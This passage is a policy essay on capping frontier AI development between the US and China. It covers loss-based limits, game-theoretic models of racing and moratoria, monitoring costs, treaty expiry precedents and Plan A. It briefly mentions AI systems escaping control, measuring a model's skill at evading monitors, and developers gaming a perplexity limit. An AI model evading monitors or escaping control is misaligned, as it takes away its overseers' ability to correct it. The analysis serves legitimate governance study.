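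The same number may also mean different things for different companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 over a passage. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 reports 0.8 and looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, which is true, since one could divide by the number of letters instead. Davidmanheim objected that a good-faith effort should not leave rivals to explain why a rule needs changing before it is fair. Chinese developers, whom nobody had consulted, would have more reason to make the same objection.

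Anthropic's chief science officer answered four days after Altman and Brockman. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them.

Most importantly, loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds later. Kaplan's examples include three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's models show a wider spread.

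| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but is third in ability. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped it and let the stronger o3 through. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. That is less true of 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again, which may be why Pachocki thinks loss is a good guide now.

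Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, thought developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. A developer could then stay under the limit on paper. Davidmanheim agreed that this was possible but expected other measures to be easier to game.

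The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Something similar happened after the 1922 treaty, which capped battleships but set no total for cruisers. Navies competed in cruisers instead, and built many at or near the maximum of 10,000 tons. A shift to reinforcement learning would also favour whoever has the most chips for it, so an identical limit on loss could let the American lead grow there, where the limit does not measure it.

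MIRI's compute limit avoids this problem because it counts every stage of training, but it ignores how well that compute is used. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. This would be more accurate than either number alone but much harder to put into a treaty with China. An inspector can check a compute total from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. To check Kaplan's measures, Chinese and American evaluators would have to test each other's unreleased models and then agree on what the results meant.

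## When both sides gain from a common cap

Even if American and Chinese inspectors could agree on a measure, each government would still have to decide whether to obey the limit or break it in secret. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two identical countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most work. In the model, cooperation becomes more stable when the countries think the dangers outweigh the advantage of finishing first. But neither country is behind, so the model can't show whether a trailing state would sign. Three models from 2026 allow for a gap, and they differ on whether it helps cooperation.

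### How much each side must fear losing control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and keeping a moratorium. The moratorium is a slow and careful race, because one of the two still gets there first. If the winner kept the moratorium, its system is safe. If it raced, its system is safe with probability s, and otherwise escapes control and ruins both states.

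A state scores 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C if anyone loses control. W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, losing is as good as winning, and if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from losing control and can be greater than 1. If W is 1 and C is 0, losing safely is as bad as losing control, as in Bessent's remark about China.

A state that secretly races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by eᴮ. Here B is (1 − s)/σ, the safety it gives up divided by the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. Every extra win is worth W. But each of its wins now carries a chance of 1 − s of turning into a disaster, which costs it the win, worth 1, as well as C. The share of its wins that it owes to cheating works out at (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × q, where q is its chance of losing if both sides keep the moratorium. It therefore does at least as well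 by keeping it when (1 − s)(1 + C) is at least W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)q, or

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × q − 1

The formula is the same for both states, but q is smaller for the leader than for the follower.

Suppose that W = 1, s = 0.9 and B = ln 2, so that cheating doubles a state's odds of winning. Suppose also that the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning if both sides keep the moratorium. The leader's chance of losing is then 0.3, so it will keep the moratorium if C is at least 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5. The follower's chance of losing is 0.7, so it needs C to be at least 10 × 0.5 × 0.7 − 1 = 2.5. If both think C is 1, the leader scores 0.70 by keeping the moratorium and 0.66 by cheating, while the follower scores 0.30 by keeping it and 0.37 by cheating.

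The same limit is therefore a greater sacrifice for the side that is behind. The follower in this example breaks the agreement because it would probably lose under it, and gambling with safety is its best chance of winning. It does so even though it has no complaint about the leader's motives or about who wrote the rules.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that the temptation to race peaks when the two states are evenly matched. If the gap is wide, the leader may pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway, and the follower may take the chance to race. But in their formulas, equality makes the moratorium easier for the follower to keep while leaving more room for a race that neither side wants. In the example, a leader with a 70 percent chance of winning pauses even against a racing rival once C passes 1.7. If C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. At the same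 C, two equal states could both keep the moratorium, since each needs a C of only 1.5, but they could also both race, because each would race if it expected the other to. If C is 3, the unequal states both pause for certain, while the equal ones still have to trust each other.

A smaller prize, W, helps both sides. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold drops from 2.5 to 1.45 and the leader's drops almost to zero.

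Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the new government safety institutes. Little of this evidence comes from China, and in their model the follower's fear decides whether the moratorium holds. The polls also mostly record whether people worry about a disaster, whereas C measures how bad one would be compared with losing the race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing. It adds that problems with trust and verification could block a moratorium even if both states wanted one.

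### How long cheating stays hidden

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rivals that can change their development speed at any time. The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate g, slower than the rivals' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the stronger system stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both rivals' profits can strike at any time. If both rivals keep level with the threshold, they are in effect under the same cap, which rises as safety research advances.

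Each rival's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with the other's. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth is worth the risk and they race. If it is above (1 − g)α, a permanent race is not stable, because each rival would gain by slowing down even if the other never did. In between, both racing and keeping to the threshold are stable, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

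If one rival starts ahead, the peaceful outcome is for the leader to hold back while the follower races to draw level, after which both keep to the threshold. This leader-first design needs no treaty and ends in parity. The leader holds back only if it expects the follower to slow down once it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival never slows scores 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. It also races if safety research is too far behind, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous.

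The analysis so far assumes that each rival sees exactly what the other has, but in practice companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only once it is deployed, so a cheat can run at full speed throughout the lag and gain a lead of L × (1 − g). The rival then reacts and both race at full speed, so the gap never closes. If safety research moves at half the speed of an all-out race and models stay hidden for six months, the cheat gains a permanent lead worth three months of full-speed work.

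In the middle range of danger, the rivals therefore keep to the threshold only if the lag is short enough, and the longest lag that works rises sharply with the danger. With the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations, and a constant hazard above the threshold, that limit is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, the rivals can keep to the threshold with any lag.

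Disclosing models before deployment therefore helps by shortening the lag, which gives a cheat less time to build a lead and less reason to try. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside a company, could do the reporting. But the report has to reach the rival, so telling only Anthropic or Washington would not shorten the lag for Beijing.

The prediction that a cheat would gain a permanent lead is probably too pessimistic for the United States and China, because it assumes that they have the same top speed and cannot copy each other. If the United States cheated, Chinese developers would recover part of the lost ground once the new American models came out, provided they learn a good deal from American models. If China cheated, the faster American industry could narrow China's lead. But even a temporary lead could matter a great deal if the cheat used it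 for a cyberattack or in a war.

Faster detection doesn't always help. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop only once and that learn after a random delay that the other has stopped. When detection is slow, a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to notice and follow in time, so endless racing becomes stable. When detection is fast, each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first destroy an outcome in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is very fast. A common cap with a signed start date avoids much of this problem because nobody has to go first. The problem is greater for a leader that pauses alone and hopes the follower will notice.

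Cheating would be quicker to detect today at a data centre that a state has declared than at an undeclared one. At a declared site, a power meter may be enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests such a meter on training disguised as ordinary use of a model and finds that over a long run it catches most attempts within a day. Undeclared data centres first have to be found. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI used public sources such as permits and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner, but an inspector can't locate a chip just by knowing who bought it.

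Governments with access to sales records and intelligence could do better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the two countries together could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips. In Gan's model of catching up, less than 1 percent of the leader's chips would match the follower's own research, so a hidden stock of that size could support a serious secret programme.

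### What monitoring is worth to each side

Gan also uses that model to set up a game about an agreement in which both countries stop capability research for 36 months and continue safety research. In the simulation, a 12-month pause by both leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone for 12 months. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer without the follower overtaking the leader. The chance falls to 7 percent with a 24-month joint pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month one. These figures again assume that the danger ends for both countries once one of them finishes. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

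Each government then compares four outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to it, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. The two countries split that 4 evenly unless one develops the technology while the other pauses. Developing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Gan chose the game's probabilities of catastrophe for illustration, and they are separate from the simulation.

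| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Breaking the cap gives a country its highest payoff if the other side never finds out. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater's payoff is only 1.0. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

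Monitoring this effective costs money. Gan measures it by the average number of findings a month it would produce if the rival were cheating, and sets the cost to each country at 27 per unit of that rate. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month, which is one every 18 months. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either side gains from the pause. At the start, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, 0.032 findings a month is enough, or one every 31 months.

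The agreement in Gan's example rests on a low standard of proof. A country that cheated at the start would get away with it 68 percent of the time, and each country refrains only because cheating would leave it worse off on average. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country is willing to buy. Amodei wanted watertight verification before he would trust a broad agreement with China, and this agreement falls far short of that.

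The threat to restart also has to be believable, and it is with the payoffs in the table, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But the game's risks are milder than those in the simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join such a race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Six months of safety research make a race survivable enough for the threat to work again, and at the baseline price the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If Gan assumes much less danger, with a race ending in catastrophe 28 percent of the time, keeping the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails after month 0.1. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, more fear makes a moratorium easier to keep. Gan's game suggests that too much fear can make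 it harder, because the agreement depends on the leader being willing to restart the race.

### Why the example lasts 18.9 months

The follower's capability does not change during the pause, but its stock of chips keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. A follower that complied for a year before breaking out would need 8.6 months to catch the leader instead of 12, and one that complied for two years would need 5.7. The leader would therefore have less time to respond, even though tests would show the same capability gap throughout.

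A shorter window gives monitors less time to detect cheating, so they have to work harder. After 18.9 months, the window falls below 6.9 months, and deterring a breakout costs more than either country gains. An inspection rule written on the first day can fail even sooner. If the treaty required monitors to detect cheating within a year, detecting it after ten months would meet that standard, but a follower that broke out in month 12 would by then have been ahead for more than a month.

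The limit falls from 18.9 months to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, and to 10.9 if it needs two. It would also fall to 10.9 months if compute doubled every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. By then, so little of the 36-month pause is left that the leader's planned restart comes before the follower could catch up. If the cost of monitoring doubles, the agreement never begins.

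The two countries can also make the limit last longer by agreeing to do the same safety research and letting inspectors check it. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the game, lowering the risk under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The payoff from pausing then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, cheating becomes less tempting, and the agreement holds for 25.5 months. Leader and follower could both accept this term fairly easily, since it requires the follower to do more safety research but doesn't restrict its chips.

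All these dates depend on invented national values, and Gan notes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The trend is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute keeps growing and nothing else improves, a frozen gap protects the leader less each month. A treaty that also limited the growth of chip stocks would slow this, but it would reopen the question of whose stock may be larger.

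The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for such an agreement, has the two countries pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Five years is more than three times as long as Gan's example lasts, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, slower chip growth or a larger gain from cooperating. Other countries, which none of the three models includes, could also end the arrangement early. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, expect that an American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

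### Parity and the response window

The 12-month window in Gan's main example depends on the follower being behind and relying mostly on copying. A follower with stronger research of its own leaves the leader less time. If the two countries are level, one that cheats is ahead from the first day, and the only question is how far ahead it must get before the other can no longer respond. Gan calls that distance a decisive lead and measures it in months of full-speed progress.

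| The two countries | Response window at the start | Agreement holds through |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, mostly copying | 12 months | month 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, own research at 42% of the leader's speed | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, same compute as the leader, no copying | 4.4 months | never begins |
| Level, a six-month lead is decisive | 6 months | never begins |
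| Level, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | month 12.4 |
| Level, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18 months | month 22.8 |

If the follower copies nothing, an agreement can start only once the leader is 4.9 months ahead of a rival with a quarter of its compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half, or 11.6 months ahead of one with equal compute. The American lead is four to nine months. Most of that range would be enough against a rival with a quarter of the compute, but even nine months would be too short against an equal.

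This makes it hard to satisfy both sides. Parity is the best answer to the charge of containment, because a trailing state that has drawn level has no ranking to complain about, but it is also when a breakout is hardest to respond to in time. A cap set above both countries' models leads to parity, so it needs the best inspections when the leader's head start has gone. A cap set below both preserves the lead and the time to respond, but it holds the trailing state in the position where, in the example based on Roussel and colleagues' formula, it needs five times as much fear as the leader to keep its word.

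The trailing state has its own reason to fear cheating, which Gan's main example mostly assumes away. The example calculates how long the follower would take to catch up, but gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. A leader that cheats has no gap to close, and its chips also multiply during the pause. If 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader would be decisive and the follower's window shrinks as compute grows, the agreement holds for 12.4 months instead of 18.9, and the follower runs out of time first. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for the stricter inspections to be in the United States.

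The danger of parity depends heavily on how large a decisive lead is. If Bauschard is right that the best model is not enough to win a war, a rival might need a lead of a year or more to leave the other side unable to respond, and an agreement between equals could last for a year or two. If a few months were enough to disable the other side's networks or steal its models, the equally matched countries in Gan's analysis could not start an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. Cheaper monitoring matters most in that case. At half the baseline cost, each country needs a response window of only 3.45 months at the start, so even a follower that has as much compute as the leader and could catch up in 4.4 months could join an agreement.

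Gan's results also suggest treating equal capability and equal power as separate questions. In the main example, each country gets half the control whether both race or both keep the pause. If the leader's share rises to 55 percent, the follower gains less from the agreement and more from breaking it, and the limit on how long the agreement lasts falls from 18.9 months to 10.8. At 60 percent it falls to 2.9. If the follower gets 55 percent, the agreement lasts until month 25.7. A leader could therefore keep its capability lead as protection against cheating and make the agreement last longer by giving up some of the advantages that come with the lead. An American president would find that hard to defend at home, and officials in Beijing would want to know what would stop the next president from taking those advantages back.

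## Expiry dates, reviews and exits

An American president can't stop a successor from taking back a concession, but a treaty can end on a date that no successor controls. If the leading state turns out to be using the limit to stay ahead, the trailing state only has to wait for the treaty to expire. But both sides can meanwhile buy chips and save up untested methods, and the race may then restart faster than it would have run without a treaty.

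Governments have four main ways to let a limit end or change, and they often put several in one treaty. The four differ most in what happens when the parties disagree.

| Device | What it does | If the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends the limit on a set date unless the parties renew it | The limit ends |
| Relaxation condition | Raises or removes the limit once the parties accept that a stated condition holds | The limit stays |
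| Scheduled review | Brings the parties together at fixed intervals to discuss changes | The limit stays |
| Right of withdrawal | Lets one party leave after a notice period | That party can leave anyway, which ends a two-party treaty |

A sunset clause therefore helps whichever side would rather race, while a relaxation condition helps whichever side can accept the limit. If the cap is below both countries' models, the leader is probably the side that can accept it. If the cap is above both, the leader has more reason to want an end date, because the cap binds it first.

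### How Finke grades the ways out

Finke looked at eight groups of earlier treaties, from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, and found none that stated what the parties had to achieve before the whole treaty would end. The treaties mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke therefore compares possible endings for an AI agreement by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the limit should loosen only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to meet the condition on paper.
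- **Verifiability:** all parties should be able to see whether the condition holds.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked before.

Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that the governments signing the agreement fear AI roughly as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. The grades are Finke's own judgements.

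| How the limit could end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
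| Parties write the condition later | n/a | n/a | High | Medium |

A fixed date gets a low grade for accuracy because AI does not become safer when a date arrives. Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high one. The medium grade for preparedness on verifiability looks generous. Finke cites a test of filters meant to stop an AI system from helping with dangerous requests. In about 3,000 hours of private testing, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers then opened a version to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that lifted its cap after the private test would have lifted it too early.

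Finke also suggests a council of experts, which might estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments could disagree with the council about which dangers matter, or how cautious to be, and would then resent having to follow it. If lifting a limit depends on an absence of incidents, somebody who wants the limit to stay can cause one. Such a condition would also be hard to meet, since one database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

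None of the four criteria covers how a condition affects the ranking of states. Sovereignty comes closest, but a state can have a legal way out and still be unable to use it without falling further behind. A trailing state would probably add a fifth criterion, that the leader can't keep the condition from ever being met. A fixed date would best satisfy that criterion.

Finke recommends combining a fixed term with conditions for relaxing the limits. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not accepted any by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer and left binding cuts to the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI moves too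 fast for that order, so Finke puts the limits first and the conditions later.

Finke makes the parties approve the conditions so that the new organisation can't impose rules that are too lax or too strict. But this lets a government that wants to race reject every proposal for five years and then refuse the extension. The other side would know this from the start and prepare for it.

### Why four months' notice

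Finke ties the notice period to the time an outside state with enough chips would need to build a data centre for them. The cap is assumed to be about what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre is due to take 12 months to build, while the fastest frontier facility completed so far took about four. A member that gives notice when construction begins is therefore free after about four months, when even the fastest builder would finish, and has eight months to spare if the outsider needs a year.

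This leaves no slack if members discover the site late. Finke notes that the notice period may also need to be shorter if construction speeds up, as it would if the cap were low enough for a smaller building to exceed it. Four months is already fairly short. In a study Finke cites, about 28 percent of 86 international agreements have notice periods of four months or less.

The clause would work differently between the United States and China. Either could announce that it was leaving and resume training four months later. That gives the other side more warning than a secret breakout would, and a state that can leave lawfully so soon has less reason to cheat. But if the leader is four to nine months ahead and stays bound during the notice period, a follower that resumes training early could close much of that gap.

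The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much harder. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. Other members could still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The rule is the same for everyone, but it is hard to imagine who would make the United States give up its chips. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably conclude that only China would be held to it.

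### Two treaties that reached their end dates

The Washington Naval Treaty shows how much preparation can go on before a limit ends. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936 and required two years' notice to end it. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, in time to end the treaty for all five powers on the first possible date. Finke's appendix puts the notice at the end of a "24-year period", but the powers had signed less than 13 years earlier, in February 1922.

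Japan's navy had begun studying a much larger battleship in the autumn of 1934, before its government gave notice. Japan laid down the first, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. It displaced about 64,000 tons, compared with the treaty's limit of 35,000. Britain started two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could.

Japan, the trailing state, had wanted the naval limits to expire, but it completed only two battleships after they ended, while the United States completed ten. An end date is worth most to a state that can build faster than its rival once the limit has gone. China might be that state if electricity and factories matter most when an AI limit ends, but if the number of advanced chips matters most, China would be in Japan's position.

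New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years. Washington and Moscow extended it in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the terms. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments did not formally agree to this. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Pugwash (2026), a conference of scientists working on disarmament, thinks the expiry removed restraint from other countries too, since every nuclear-armed state is modernising its arsenal. In May 2026 the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* reported that Washington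 and Moscow were not negotiating a replacement.

The expiry date was unrelated to whether the limits were still useful, and it happened to arrive when the two governments were on bad terms. An AI treaty could likewise come up for renewal in the middle of a crisis over Taiwan.

China's refusal to join talks on a successor also matters for AI. The Trump administration wanted China to take part in 2020, when China's arsenal was far smaller. Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, said China would be happy to join the next day if the United States came down to its level. China was rejecting limits that would leave it behind, and an end date alone would not have changed that.

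### The treaty that gave up its end date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a limited initial term because states without nuclear weapons asked for one. The American and Soviet drafts had no time limit, and Italy, among others, objected to giving up nuclear weapons permanently while five states kept theirs. Under the compromise, the parties would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970 and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

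According to the United Nations (1995), three proposals arrived before the deadline of 5 May 1995. Canada and more than a hundred other states wanted an indefinite extension. Mexico wanted the same, but with more attention to disarmament. Indonesia and ten other states proposed 25-year periods, each starting automatically unless a majority decided otherwise.

The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains that Canada's proposal needed only a majority, but the parties wanted consensus on such an important decision if possible. That gave the doubtful states bargaining power. On 11 May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The text, reproduced by FAS (1996), justifies the extension on the grounds that "a majority exists", so nobody had to vote against it.

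In return the non-nuclear states received several promises that had no legal force, which the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995) describes as part of a "politically binding package". The nuclear states accepted disarmament principles that called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce arsenals. The parties agreed to hold preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, and passed a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Shortly before the conference, the five nuclear states had also made declarations about not using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. The United States had dropped its demand for an option to leave the test ban easily after ten years.

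The results have been mixed. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. They have agreed neither a treaty on bomb material nor a Middle East zone. The United States and Russia have far smaller arsenals than in 1995, but they made most of the cuts through agreements with each other, which the non-nuclear states had no power to enforce.

Many non-nuclear states think that the nuclear states have not kept their side of the bargain. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, which represents most developing countries in the treaty, insists that the indefinite extension "does not imply the indefinite possession" of nuclear arsenals. It also regards improving existing weapons as breaking promises the nuclear states made during the test ban negotiations. Finke counts 95 signatories of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons.

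The May 2026 review conference didn't settle the complaint. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the first draft of the final document included the principle about indefinite possession, criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, and a reference to a successor to New START. All three were gone by the fourth version. Disagreement over Iran then made this the third conference in a row to fail, so even the weaker document was never adopted. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, accused the five nuclear states of intimidating others to weaken the text. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

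The treaty is still in force, and the next review is in 2031. A failed review changes nothing, so it puts little pressure on states content with the status quo. In 1995 the non-nuclear states could still have refused an indefinite extension, but they gave up that power in exchange for promises that mostly had no deadlines.

Some experts think they were right to do so. One expert interviewed in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) calls a single fixed-term extension a "death sentence", because the treaty would have expired after 10 or 25 years and endangered the whole system. This is a good argument against one more fixed term, but a weaker one against Indonesia's proposal, which would have continued the treaty by default while letting the non-nuclear majority end it every 25 years. The threat of ending it might have made the nuclear states take disarmament more seriously,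 although it could also have made every fourth or fifth review a crisis.

China would have more power in a two-party AI agreement than any single non-nuclear state had in 1995, because the limit could not be renewed without China's consent. If the United States later asked China to give up the end date, the experience of 1995 suggests that China should get what it wants before it agrees.

### A pause with a planned restart

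Plan A tries to make the ending part of its design. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Six people wrote *AI 2040*, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), which had the first look at it in July.

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Companies have to publish their research, and the governments decide which new algorithms are too dangerous to use, so AI improves mostly because companies add chips. A pause runs from 2035, when AI matches top human experts, to 2040, after which both countries build superintelligence. During the pause, each country declares its chips, inspectors audit the data centres, and training takes place only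 in audited clusters. Each country regulates its own companies.

The plan also has to cope with a deal that collapses before 2040, when both sides would own far more chips than in 2029. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that ten times as many chips make a runaway acceleration in AI about five times faster. On that basis, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that an acceleration that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Forethought adds that companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the governments had banned, which a cheat could start using at once.

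Plan A would make the build-up reversible. As summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's proposal would let each side destroy the other's new computing power if the deal broke down. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending a signal.

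Forethought doubts that a government would carry this out. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return, along with much of its economy, because factories and robots would have to be destroyed too. Instead, it could race and keep everything. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects to suffer if it attacks, but here that expectation would discourage China from punishing the cheat. Forethought would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave less for a cheat to exploit, but it would make secret projects harder to contain, because algorithms leak more easily than chips.

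### Five years against 18.9 months

Both Plan A's pause and Finke's first term last 60 months, far longer than the 18.9 for which cooperation holds in Gan's main example.

At the rate of chip growth that Gan assumes, a follower that broke out near the end of a 60-month pause would catch the leader in a little over a month. Finke's two-year extension would cut this response window to about nine days. Solving Gan's equations for 60 months shows that the agreement would last only if monitoring cost at most about a sixth of the baseline. If it cost half, cooperation would fail at about month 37. These figures treat Finke's cap as a complete freeze in capability, which it is not, and Finke's proposal doesn't limit how many chips a country owns.

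Plan A looks better at first, because computing power grows more slowly during its pause. In Gan's example, it grows fourfold a year. Forethought quotes a supplement to Plan A in which it grows by a factor of about 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. The table shows how long cooperation holds at different growth rates, with Gan's other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Follower six months behind, mostly copying | Two level countries, 12-month lead is decisive |
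|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Gan) | 18.9 months | 12.4 months |
| 2 times | 42 months | 22 months |
| 1.6 times | 65 months | 32 months |
| 1.3 times | 134 months | 60 months |

A five-year pause is therefore possible in Gan's model if chips grow by no more than about 1.6 times a year and the follower still depends on copying. But Plan A would narrow the gap between the two countries. Its algorithms are public, and Forethought reports that by 2040 the United States would own 35 percent of the world's computing power, down from 80 percent before the deal, and China 20 percent, up from 8. The column for level countries is probably the better guide, and in that column the pause lasts five years only at the slowest rate of growth.

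Even that may be optimistic. Gan's countries pause when AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A's pause starts near the top of Gan's scale. If a breakout from there took days, as Forethought fears, a country that cheated would need far less than a 12-month lead.

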